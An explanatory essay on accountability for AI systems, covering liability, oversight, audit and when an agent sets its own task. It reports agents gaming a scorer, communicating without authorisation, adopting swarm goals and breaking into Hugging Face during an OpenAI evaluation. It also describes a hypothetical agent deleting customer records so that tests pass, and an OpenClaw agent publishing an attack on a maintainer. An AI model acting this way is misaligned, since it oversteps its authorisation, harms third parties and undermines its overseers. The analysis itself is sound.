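# Accountability for AI systems with human-set tasks and for systems that set their own

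## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Accountability for AI systems is the set of laws, regulations and working practices through which people answer for what an AI system does. It applies to a bank whose software turns down loan applicants, a hospital that uses a trained model to read scans, and a company whose AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction) does business on its behalf. The three main mechanisms are liability, which determines who bears the loss after harm has happened; human oversight, which gives a person the means to intervene while the system runs; and audits, which check a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria.

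"Accountability" has no agreed meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Work on AI at least has a common starting point in a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published in 2007.

### Bovens's definition

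In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens wanted to find out whether the European Union had an accountability deficit, so he needed a test that an official or an agency could pass or fail. Ordinary political usage didn't provide one, because "accountability" had become a term of praise, more or less a synonym for good government. Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

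A minister who answers to parliament reports what the department did and why. Members of parliament ask whether the figures are complete and whether the decision was proper. They then approve or condemn the minister's conduct, and a condemnation may end in a call for the minister to resign. On Bovens's view, a minister who could not face any such consequence would only have supplied information. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a penalty, though not its use. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and still get wrongs put right. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

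Transparency alone does not meet the definition. An agency that publishes all its files has not answered to anyone in particular, though the files may later be useful to a court. Much of what people call control also falls outside the definition, because orders, budgets and regulations steer conduct in advance, while accountability comes afterward. Bovens admits that the distinction is not sharp, because an official who expects awkward questions will often act differently beforehand.

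### Applying the definition to AI

Bovens was writing about public officials. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how his narrow definition later informed research on "algorithmic accountability". The parts of that definition apply to AI systems without much difficulty. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), the actors are the developers, deployers, manufacturers or users of AI systems, and the forum is a court, a supervisor or an auditor. The actor must be able to explain things such as the models and data it used, the system's intended use and how it might malfunction.

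*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the researcher Maranke Wieringa's version of accountability, under which developers and users must justify a system's design, use, decisions and outcomes to bodies such as regulators. Bovens's minister explains the minister's own conduct, or that of a department under the minister's orders, but a developer in Wieringa's version must also explain a machine's decisions, which possibly nobody at the company made or even saw.

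In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a series of stages that begins when a person delegates a task to an AI system. A forum then asks for an explanation, debates the response and reaches a judgement, requesting more information if it needs to. Depending on the setting, the forum might be a manager who reviews developers' work, a regulator who investigates a company, or voters who judge a politician's policy on AI. The next stage is a sanction, which Kun considers necessary for accountability, followed by a change to the system. He makes that change a separate stage because he thinks the purpose of accountability is to protect the people whom the system affects, and punishing someone for past errors protects them only if the next version is better.

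Kun is inconsistent about who the actor is. In some passages, Kun says we should be able to question and sanction the AI system, but in others the actor is a "responsible party" who answers questions about the system. Under present law, only a responsible party can be the actor.

### Why a person or a company has to answer

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings and companies have it, which is why a customer can sue a company and a prosecutor can charge one. AI systems do not have it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so anyone with a complaint has to find a person or an organisation to hold responsible.

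The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reasoned from the same premise in July 2026. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harms that nobody caused deliberately and does not bind the courts. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the argument, AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility must fall on others.

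Nguyen and colleagues think the obstacle goes beyond current law. They argue that neither engineering nor regulation can make it possible to imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. They say the same about suing one, which looks like a mistake. Companies have no body or conscience either, and legislators made it possible to sue them. Companies do, however, have money and people who mind losing it. The Law Commission mentions legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" option for reform.

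That leaves the people and organisations around the system, who have three main roles. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it instructions. One company can play all three roles, and several companies can share one, as in an example from the Law Commission. A healthcare provider wants an AI system that helps with diagnosis, so it hires a contractor. The contractor obtains a large existing model from the firm that trained it, then trains the model further on medical data that a specialist data firm has helped to prepare. Another firm writes the software around the model, and the provider's own clinicians use the product on patients. The healthcare provider is the deployer and the clinicians are the users, but at least three firms have helped develop the system.

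Bovens, borrowing a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for which part. Courts often avoid having to find the individual at fault by holding the organisation to account as a whole. When a chain of separate companies is involved, a court still has to choose among them. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, liability fell on the producer of the drink and not on the retailer. For AI, the Law Commission considers the duties of each company in the chain currently unclear. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the Taskforce's statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it does while running on its own.

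### Narrow and general-purpose AI

How much any of these parties can know in advance about a system's work depends partly on whether the system is narrow or general-purpose. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Examples are AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go, and programs that recognise handwritten numbers. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. For example, a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT can draft a letter, write computer code and answer a question about employment law.

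The Law Commission describes machine learning, in which a system is trained on data instead of having its rules written out, as not strictly tied to one task. That is true of the technique and of the largest models, but not of every system built with it. AlphaGo, for example, only plays Go. Developers can also fine-tune a general model for a narrower job by training it further on specialised examples. The diagnostic system in the hospital example started out as a general model.

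A deployer can tell roughly what a narrow system will do from its description. A general-purpose system gets its tasks later, from whoever instructs it. The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how far it chooses its own steps or tasks. A person can ask even the most capable model to translate one paragraph, which is as definite a task as any.

### Liability, oversight and audit

New York City's MyCity chatbot illustrates liability. The city offered it to people who were starting or running a business, and it gave them bad legal advice. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, it told them that an owner could take a cut of the workers' tips and could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. If a café owner followed the advice about tips and later had to repay her staff, liability would determine whether she bore that loss herself or could recover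 it from the city, and whether the city could recover it from a supplier. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard researchers whose work the article describes, count this among the easier cases because the chatbot has a clear owner who remains responsible for fixing mistakes and compensating people. No court has tested that view in a judgment about MyCity.

A claim of this sort often rests on negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than was reasonable. She must also prove that the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. In Bovens's terms, the court is the forum and the damages are the consequence, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* accordingly treats liability as one part of accountability.

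The hospital example also illustrates oversight. An AI system reads a scan and proposes a diagnosis and perhaps a treatment plan. Before the patient hears anything, a clinician with the right training reviews the proposal and changes it where necessary. The Law Commission puts this near one end of a range. At the other end is a customer-service chatbot whose answers no human sees unless a customer complains. Strictly speaking, the clinician's check is control rather than accountability, because it happens before any harm and before anyone has to explain what went wrong. But it means someone can later be called to explain. If the clinician approves a wrong diagnosis, the hospital, a professional tribunal or a court can ask why.

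A roadworthiness inspection is an everyday example of an audit. A state-approved mechanic examines a car and either certifies that it is fit for the road or refuses to. Kun uses the example to point out that car companies submit to inspection because the law forces them to, and he thinks that neither the law nor the market yet puts comparable pressure on AI companies.

AI auditors have borrowed much from an older method of detecting discrimination, in which two testers who are alike in nearly everything except, for example, ethnicity approach the same landlord. One pair proves little, but a pattern across many pairs and landlords is hard to explain away. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed examining algorithms in a similar way, with real or simulated users, alongside direct inspection of the code. Victor Ojewale and colleagues later reviewed 435 auditing tools and divided auditing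 into seven stages, from discovering that there is a system to examine, through collecting data and analysing performance, to publicising the results and pressing for change. Auditors also depend on the records organisations keep. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that, on Bovens's model, any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help someone give an account to a forum.

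### The standard of comparison

A court, a clinician and an auditor all compare what happened with a standard for what ought to have happened. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on a study of public accountability by Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, describe two old sources of such standards. In ancient Athens, elected officials defended their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, and citizens could disagree about what counted as governing well. Managerial accountability grew out of estate auditing, in which an owner gave a steward authority to run the estate and an auditor then checked the steward's accounts against clear standards.

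Accountability for AI has so far looked more like the steward's kind. Cranefield and Oren report broad agreement among scholars that accountability applies to those who perform tasks for others, and Kun's chain starts with the delegation of a task. In the examples, the clinician knows the system was supposed to find what is wrong in the scan and can check whether it did, and the mechanic knows the car is for driving on public roads. The Law Commission remarks that it might be hard to prove negligence against a healthcare provider that used a diagnostic system as intended and otherwise behaved reasonably, and "as intended" refers to a task that somebody had in mind.

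Some standards apply to an AI system regardless of its task. Software that rejects tenants because of their ethnicity is unlawful whatever its instructions were. Auditors of hiring software can apply the four-fifths rule without knowing what the employer asked for. Under this American rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. Standards like these limit what a system may do. Within those limits, most of the detail about what it should have done, including which files it should have used and how far it should have gone, comes from the person who gave it the task.

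In July 2026, during a security test, autonomous agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Harvard Magazine reports that this surprised the people who had built them. An instruction to break into Hugging Face would have given a court or an auditor a definite standard for judging the agents' conduct. How well do liability, oversight and audit work when people set the task? What can serve as the standard when the system chooses its own steps, departs from its goal or decides what to work on?

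## When does an AI system set its own task?

A software company uses an AI agent to maintain its product, an ordering system for small shops. The product has a database of customer records, and a set of automated tests checks whether the code still works. Four things might happen:

(a) The company tells the agent to run the tests at two every morning and email the results to an engineer, and the agent does exactly that. This is a *fixed task* because people specify the task and the limits within which the system performs it.

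(b) Some tests fail, and the engineer tells the agent to fix them. The agent reads the error messages, traces them to faulty code, rewrites it and runs the tests again. These are *chosen steps*, because people set the goal and the system chooses the intermediate tasks.

(c) The engineer gives the same instruction, but the tests fail because some old customer records are incomplete. The agent deletes the records and the tests pass. This is a *departure*, in which the system pursues an aim or does a task that the people in charge neither set nor authorised.

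(d) The company tells the agent to improve the product as it sees fit. The agent looks at the sales figures and decides to change the prices. It has an *open mandate*, which means people have authorised it to decide which tasks to take up.

The deletion and the price change are both self-set tasks because the agent gave them to itself. In (d) alone, the company had told the agent that it could do this.

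Here, verbs such as "decide" and "choose" describe an agent's behaviour and imply nothing about an inner life. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. For that study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, files and other tools.

### Where the lines fall

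Deleting the records was also, in a sense, a step the agent chose toward the engineer's goal. It counts as a departure because permission to fix the tests did not include permission to destroy customer data. Nobody had written that limit down, and people seldom do, because they expect whoever takes the instruction to know it. A plumber who comes to stop a leak can lift a floorboard without asking, but she needs permission to knock down the kitchen wall, even if the pipe is behind it.

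Whether an act is a chosen step or a departure depends on how much the instruction reasonably covers, and people will disagree about some acts. If the agent in (b) had switched off an unreliable test instead of repairing anything, some engineers would accept that and others would call it cheating. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied is a similarly unclear case. In a conflict over keeping some information confidential, it had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. This did respond to the request in a way, but it also left the owner with an agent that couldn't use email.

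A bad result doesn't by itself mean that an AI system has set its own task. If an engineer asks an agent to rewrite some code and the new code charges one shop twice, the agent has done its assigned work badly, as a human programmer might.

Giving an agent an open mandate differs only in degree from letting it choose the steps towards a set goal, since "improve the product" is a goal too. But the engineer who asks for passing tests knows what finished work looks like and can check each step against it, while the company that asks for improvement leaves the agent to work out what would count as one. The mandate still has limits. The company authorised the agent to change the prices shops pay only if "the product" includes those prices. If everyone there took the instruction to be about code, the agent went beyond it by changing them.

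Instructions also have to come from people with authority over the agent. Some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people who had no such authority. If a stranger emails the maintenance agent and persuades it to send the customer list, the task isn't self-set, because a human set it. It is still a departure, because the stranger wasn't in charge. A record of permission in the agent's own notes doesn't change this unless the people in charge actually gave that permission.

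### Autonomy over means and over goals

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished an agent that can choose how to reach a goal from one that also has goals of its own. In his account, an agent with its own goals adopts someone else's only when doing so serves a goal it already has. The same year, the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno built a formal framework in which an object is an agent when it serves a goal, no matter whose goal it is. Even a cup is an agent while someone uses it to hold a drink. An *autonomous* agent in their framework has motivations and generates its own goals from them.

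A system that chooses its own steps needs autonomy only over means, while an open mandate gives it some autonomy over goals. A departure can involve either kind. The agent that deletes customer records is still working toward the engineer's goal, so it shows autonomy only over means. The agent that changes prices has much more freedom, but the company gave it that freedom. A court or an auditor therefore needs to know what people permitted as well as how much the system decided.

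Recent schemes for classifying agents mostly don't measure whether a system sets its own task. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates agents on autonomy, power to affect their surroundings, complexity of goals, and generality. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches it. Reuth Mirsky's scale has six levels. An agent at level 2 carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, and an agent at level 3 also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. Shapira and colleagues put their own agents at level 2, which is risky because such an agent can act on a real email account without noticing when it should stop.

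People often use the word "autonomous" to cover generality, task-setting and supervision, but these are separate properties. A general-purpose model can do a fixed task, and a narrow system can generate its own exercises, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing practice games against itself. The nightly test in (a) could run unsupervised for years, while a company could give its agent an open mandate and still have a manager approve every price change before customers see it.

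Some researchers build systems to invent their own tasks. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, plays Minecraft, a building game where a bad choice harms nobody. It has an open mandate to discover as many different things as possible. A language model proposes each task based on the character's location and inventory, so in a desert it may propose collecting sand and cactus before iron.

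OpenClaw offers some of the same freedom with real email accounts and files. By default it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it can also start jobs at set times. In principle an agent could keep adding tasks to its own list and working through them, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied almost never did. They asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this, although the researchers saw no change after fixing their setup. They observed only a handful of agents, running models from early 2026, so the result is weak evidence about later, more persistent agents.

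### The Hugging Face incident

These definitions are hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 because the agents' assignment was itself a hacking exercise. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test problems that measures how well AI models can attack software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in one target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The evaluation group METR examined the agents' records afterward. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it got the data any other way. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. So people had set the goal and some firm limits and left the steps to the agent, much as the engineer does in (b).

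OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 7. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

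OpenAI had asked the agents to attack one program through one flaw, which did not include attacking Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and that OpenAI had described them as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". On this early account, the attack could be seen as a step the agents chose towards a human-set task, but pursuing the task's goal did not make the attack part of the task. The agents' written reasoning shows that they had registered the limit. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point.

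The agents broke in partly because many of their tasks were impossible. METR estimates that in perhaps 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw gave no access to the data. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Much of what followed was an effort to understand or deceive that program. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version made no such check and they could have submitted the answers they already had.

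The two investigations differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the attack had more to do with learning how the scorer worked. It used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the tools had to pick one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. METR did not check the classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference does not affect the definitions, because nobody had authorised the agents to enter another company's servers for either purpose.

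More importantly, OpenAI found that four patterns of behaviour contributed to the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The last goes further than anything in (c), where the maintenance agent breaks a limit but keeps the engineer's goal. Some of the OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one wrote. Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so they can't have been aiming only for a better score for themselves. They had adopted a new goal that nobody at OpenAI had set.

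One agent also mistook another agent's message for permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems and noted that its instructions covered the target, not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The message may have looked to it like an ordinary instruction. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain kinds of training. But no agent on that message board had the authority to widen another's assignment, so running the code was a departure from the agent's assignment even though its reasoning describes the action as approved.

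Some agents refused, but they were rare. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. It also found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. These numbers shouldn't be read as a fixed trait of the models, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI is reporting on its own safeguards, but the size of the effect suggests that how often an agent departs from its task depends heavily on how people deploy it.

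OpenAI's agents were not the only ones to improvise. METR notes that other incidents, involving other companies' agents, had also featured unauthorised message boards.

### An agent that picked its own projects

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh turned down a piece of code from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that, after low-quality submissions from coding agents, the project began requiring a human to show that they understood any new code. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Shambaugh closed the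 request and the agent replied with a link to its blog post about him. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologised.

Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent, MJ Rathbun, to act as an autonomous scientific coder, finding bugs in open-source scientific software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. It was to find suitable projects, schedule its own work and blog about it often. When it reported someone's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This is an open mandate, though it covers only one line of work. The operator had also told MJ Rathbun to set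 up reminders for almost everything and manage them itself, which may help explain why it acted alone when other OpenClaw agents that month kept asking for instructions.

It is unclear whether the attack on Shambaugh was within the agent's mandate. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it before it was published. Nobody can verify this, because the operator is anonymous and the only activity logs come from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it with no agent involved. His evidence for the first possibility includes research too fast for a human to have done by hand and a continuous 59-hour run of activity. The estimates are his own, and he was the target, but he also sets out the evidence against his view. If the operator did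 order the post, it wasn't a self-set task, and accountability is no harder to assign than when someone writes a nasty article with a word processor.

Suppose that Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right. The agent worked from a file, which OpenClaw calls its "soul" document, with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Its "Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, followed by the sentence "Everything else is fair game." A thousand words of personal abuse looks like a breach of that rule, which would make the post a departure from an open mandate. But someone else could read the same file as permission to hit back, and the instructions are so loose that they hardly settle which reading is right.

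Another problem with using the file as a standard is that the agent may have written parts of it. OpenClaw lets agents edit their own instructions, and this file included an invitation to do so. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared. If the agent added that line, an investigator who checks the agent's conduct against the file is partly checking it against the agent's own words.

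### Do all of a system's goals come from people?

Someone could accept all these facts and still deny that an AI system ever sets its own task. They could argue that people choose the training data, the rewards and the instructions, so any goal the system pursues must come from those choices. The findings about Hugging Face fit this view quite well. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe for hidden files and test code, and it believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. MJ Rathbun's combativeness could also have come directly from its operator's file.

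Some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In 2015, the law professor Jack Balkin argued that when AI causes injury, the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes him as an opponent. Ryan Calo, another law professor, saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. On this view, talk of a system's "own" task distracts from the people who built and used it.

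Arbel and colleagues answer that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. They say a system's goals emerge from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. That seems true of the Hugging Face agents, but it shows less than Arbel and colleagues want it to. If no human controlled how a goal arose, then no human chose it, but the goal may still not belong to the AI system in any deeper sense. The four cases don't depend on whether it does.

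A simpler reply is that causing something is different from authorising it. If a bank pays its staff a bonus for every account they open, and some of them open fake ones, the bonus caused the fraud and the bank may deserve blame for offering it. But the bank did not tell anyone to open fake accounts, and an auditor would be wrong to write that the staff had done as they were told. Similarly, OpenAI's training helped to cause the attack on Hugging Face, but its instructions limited the agents to a single target. Balkin could agree with all of this. Even if only people can answer for an AI system, it matters whether they set the task or failed to prevent it.

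An operator can also permit behaviour by tolerating it. If the software company learns that its agent deletes customer records to make tests pass, and leaves it running, the next deletion looks less like a departure and more like company practice. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and gaining disallowed internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or its significance. If they had known and let the agents continue, it would be harder to call the July messages unauthorised. MJ Rathbun's operator has less of an excuse. After hearing about the angry response to the post, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and the agent was still running six days after it published the attack.

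## How well do existing rules work when people fix the task?

It is easy to check whether the software company's agent ran the nightly tests at two in the morning and emailed the results. If existing rules work for any AI system, they should work for one with a fixed task like this.

Lawmakers, regulators or courts have already dealt with AI in driving, medical devices and customer service, and on the whole the rules work in these fields. The evidence is thin, though. It is mostly a British statute that isn't fully in force, American guidance illustrated with hypothetical devices, a jury verdict under appeal, and a Canadian ruling involving only $812.

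### Driving

A car that can safely drive itself along a dry motorway may not be able to do so on a snowy farm track. A system's *operational design domain* is the engineering term for the conditions in which it is approved to drive, which can include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day. Within those conditions the car makes many small choices about steering and braking, but its task is fixed, because people have decided that it should drive, where to, and under what conditions.

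The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts this idea into law under the name "locations and circumstances". A minister can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. A car can pass this test for motorways but fail it for city streets, so the authorisation has to state where and when the car may drive itself, which feature does the driving, and how to switch that feature on and off.

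The standard is high but does not require perfection. The government's safety principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the car's manufacturer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute and financial standing, and its name goes on a public register. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

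Suppose a woman is behind the wheel on an authorised stretch of motorway, with the self-driving feature on, and the car breaks the speed limit. She would have committed an offence in an ordinary car, but under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* she is the "user-in-charge" and does not commit offences that arise from the way the car is driven. She must still be fit and qualified to drive, and pay any tolls.

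If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time to do so and keep driving safely until that time runs out. After that, she generally loses her protection. The authorisation rules require the car to deal safely with her not responding, and she keeps her protection if the offence happens because it failed to do so.

These rules cover criminal offences. If the car injures someone, insurers pay compensation under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The 2024 Act has no real track record yet. The government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Maílis Carrilho (2026) of the website Net Zero Compare.

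American law provided no such clear handover of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Electrek, an electric-car news site, describes the crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students.

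Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla came to about $243 million, of which roughly $43 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, and Tesla alone has to pay them.

The plaintiffs relied entirely on strict liability, which requires compensation for harm without proof of fault, so the jury had to decide whether the car was defective but didn't have to find that Tesla had been careless. The main legal objection to the $200 million in punitive damages is based on this. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.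 It argues that Tesla followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings, and sold the car to a driver who ignored them. The group also says the award exceeds Florida's statutory cap, and that the Constitution would allow punitive damages no larger than the compensation.

The objection is serious, but it concerns the punishment. Even if it succeeds completely, Tesla could still owe the $43 million. In a brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups also dispute the finding of liability, which they say would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

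The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was, and that defects in the car contributed to the crash, as Mike Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, is still open. In the latest report, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (November 2026), Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, rather than any defect, caused the collision.

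The British Act would not have settled this dispute. Autopilot needed an attentive driver, so it would not have counted as self-driving, and McGee would have been treated as an ordinary driver. The Act does help with one of the plaintiffs' complaints because, as Carrilho notes, it creates offences to stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving.

### Medical devices

A manufacturer can improve a medical device that uses AI after it goes on sale by retraining it on new data. This is awkward for a regulator that approves products one version at a time. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception, now *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, for changes that follow a "predetermined change control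 plan" the FDA has already approved.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how such a plan works. One of its examples is a monitor for intensive care that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it so that it gives fewer false alarms. The process goes like this:

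1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans to make. It also states how often they will happen, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model and testing it, and fixes the passing score in advance. The monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original version's. The data for the test must be separate from the data for training.
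3. It assesses the risks and benefits of the changes and explains how the testing will keep the risks under control.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. It can ask for revisions, and if the problems persist it can authorise the device without the plan.
5. Later, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and tells users, without going back to the FDA. If the version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record this and leave the change out.

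The guidance isn't binding, but breaking an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction.

A change can fall outside the plan even when it is an improvement. In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do. The manufacturer has to apply again before advertising this, because the plan covered only better detection and contained no method for testing predictions. A company that makes software for analysing skin lesions can add new smartphones if their cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but it needs a new application to switch to thermal cameras or offer the software directly to patients.

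The FDA will consider plans under which the software updates itself, even continuously or differently in each hospital. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far such updates can go. The device must still keep the intended use for which the FDA authorised it. A monitor that retrains itself every night could therefore change how it detects instability, but could not switch to detecting something else.

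The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three core documents: the list of changes, the protocol and the assessment. It still sets out when a change needs a new application, as Charley Brown and Gregory Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The monitor and the skin software are hypothetical examples written by the FDA. They illustrate the rule clearly but don't show how often manufacturers follow it or whether patients do better as a result.

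### Customer service

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. The airline's chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for its cheaper bereavement fare after booking, but staff later said they couldn't. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

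Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". Business Law Today reports that the airline pointed to a link in the chatbot's answer that led to the correct policy, and said it would update the chatbot. At the tribunal, Air Canada also argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

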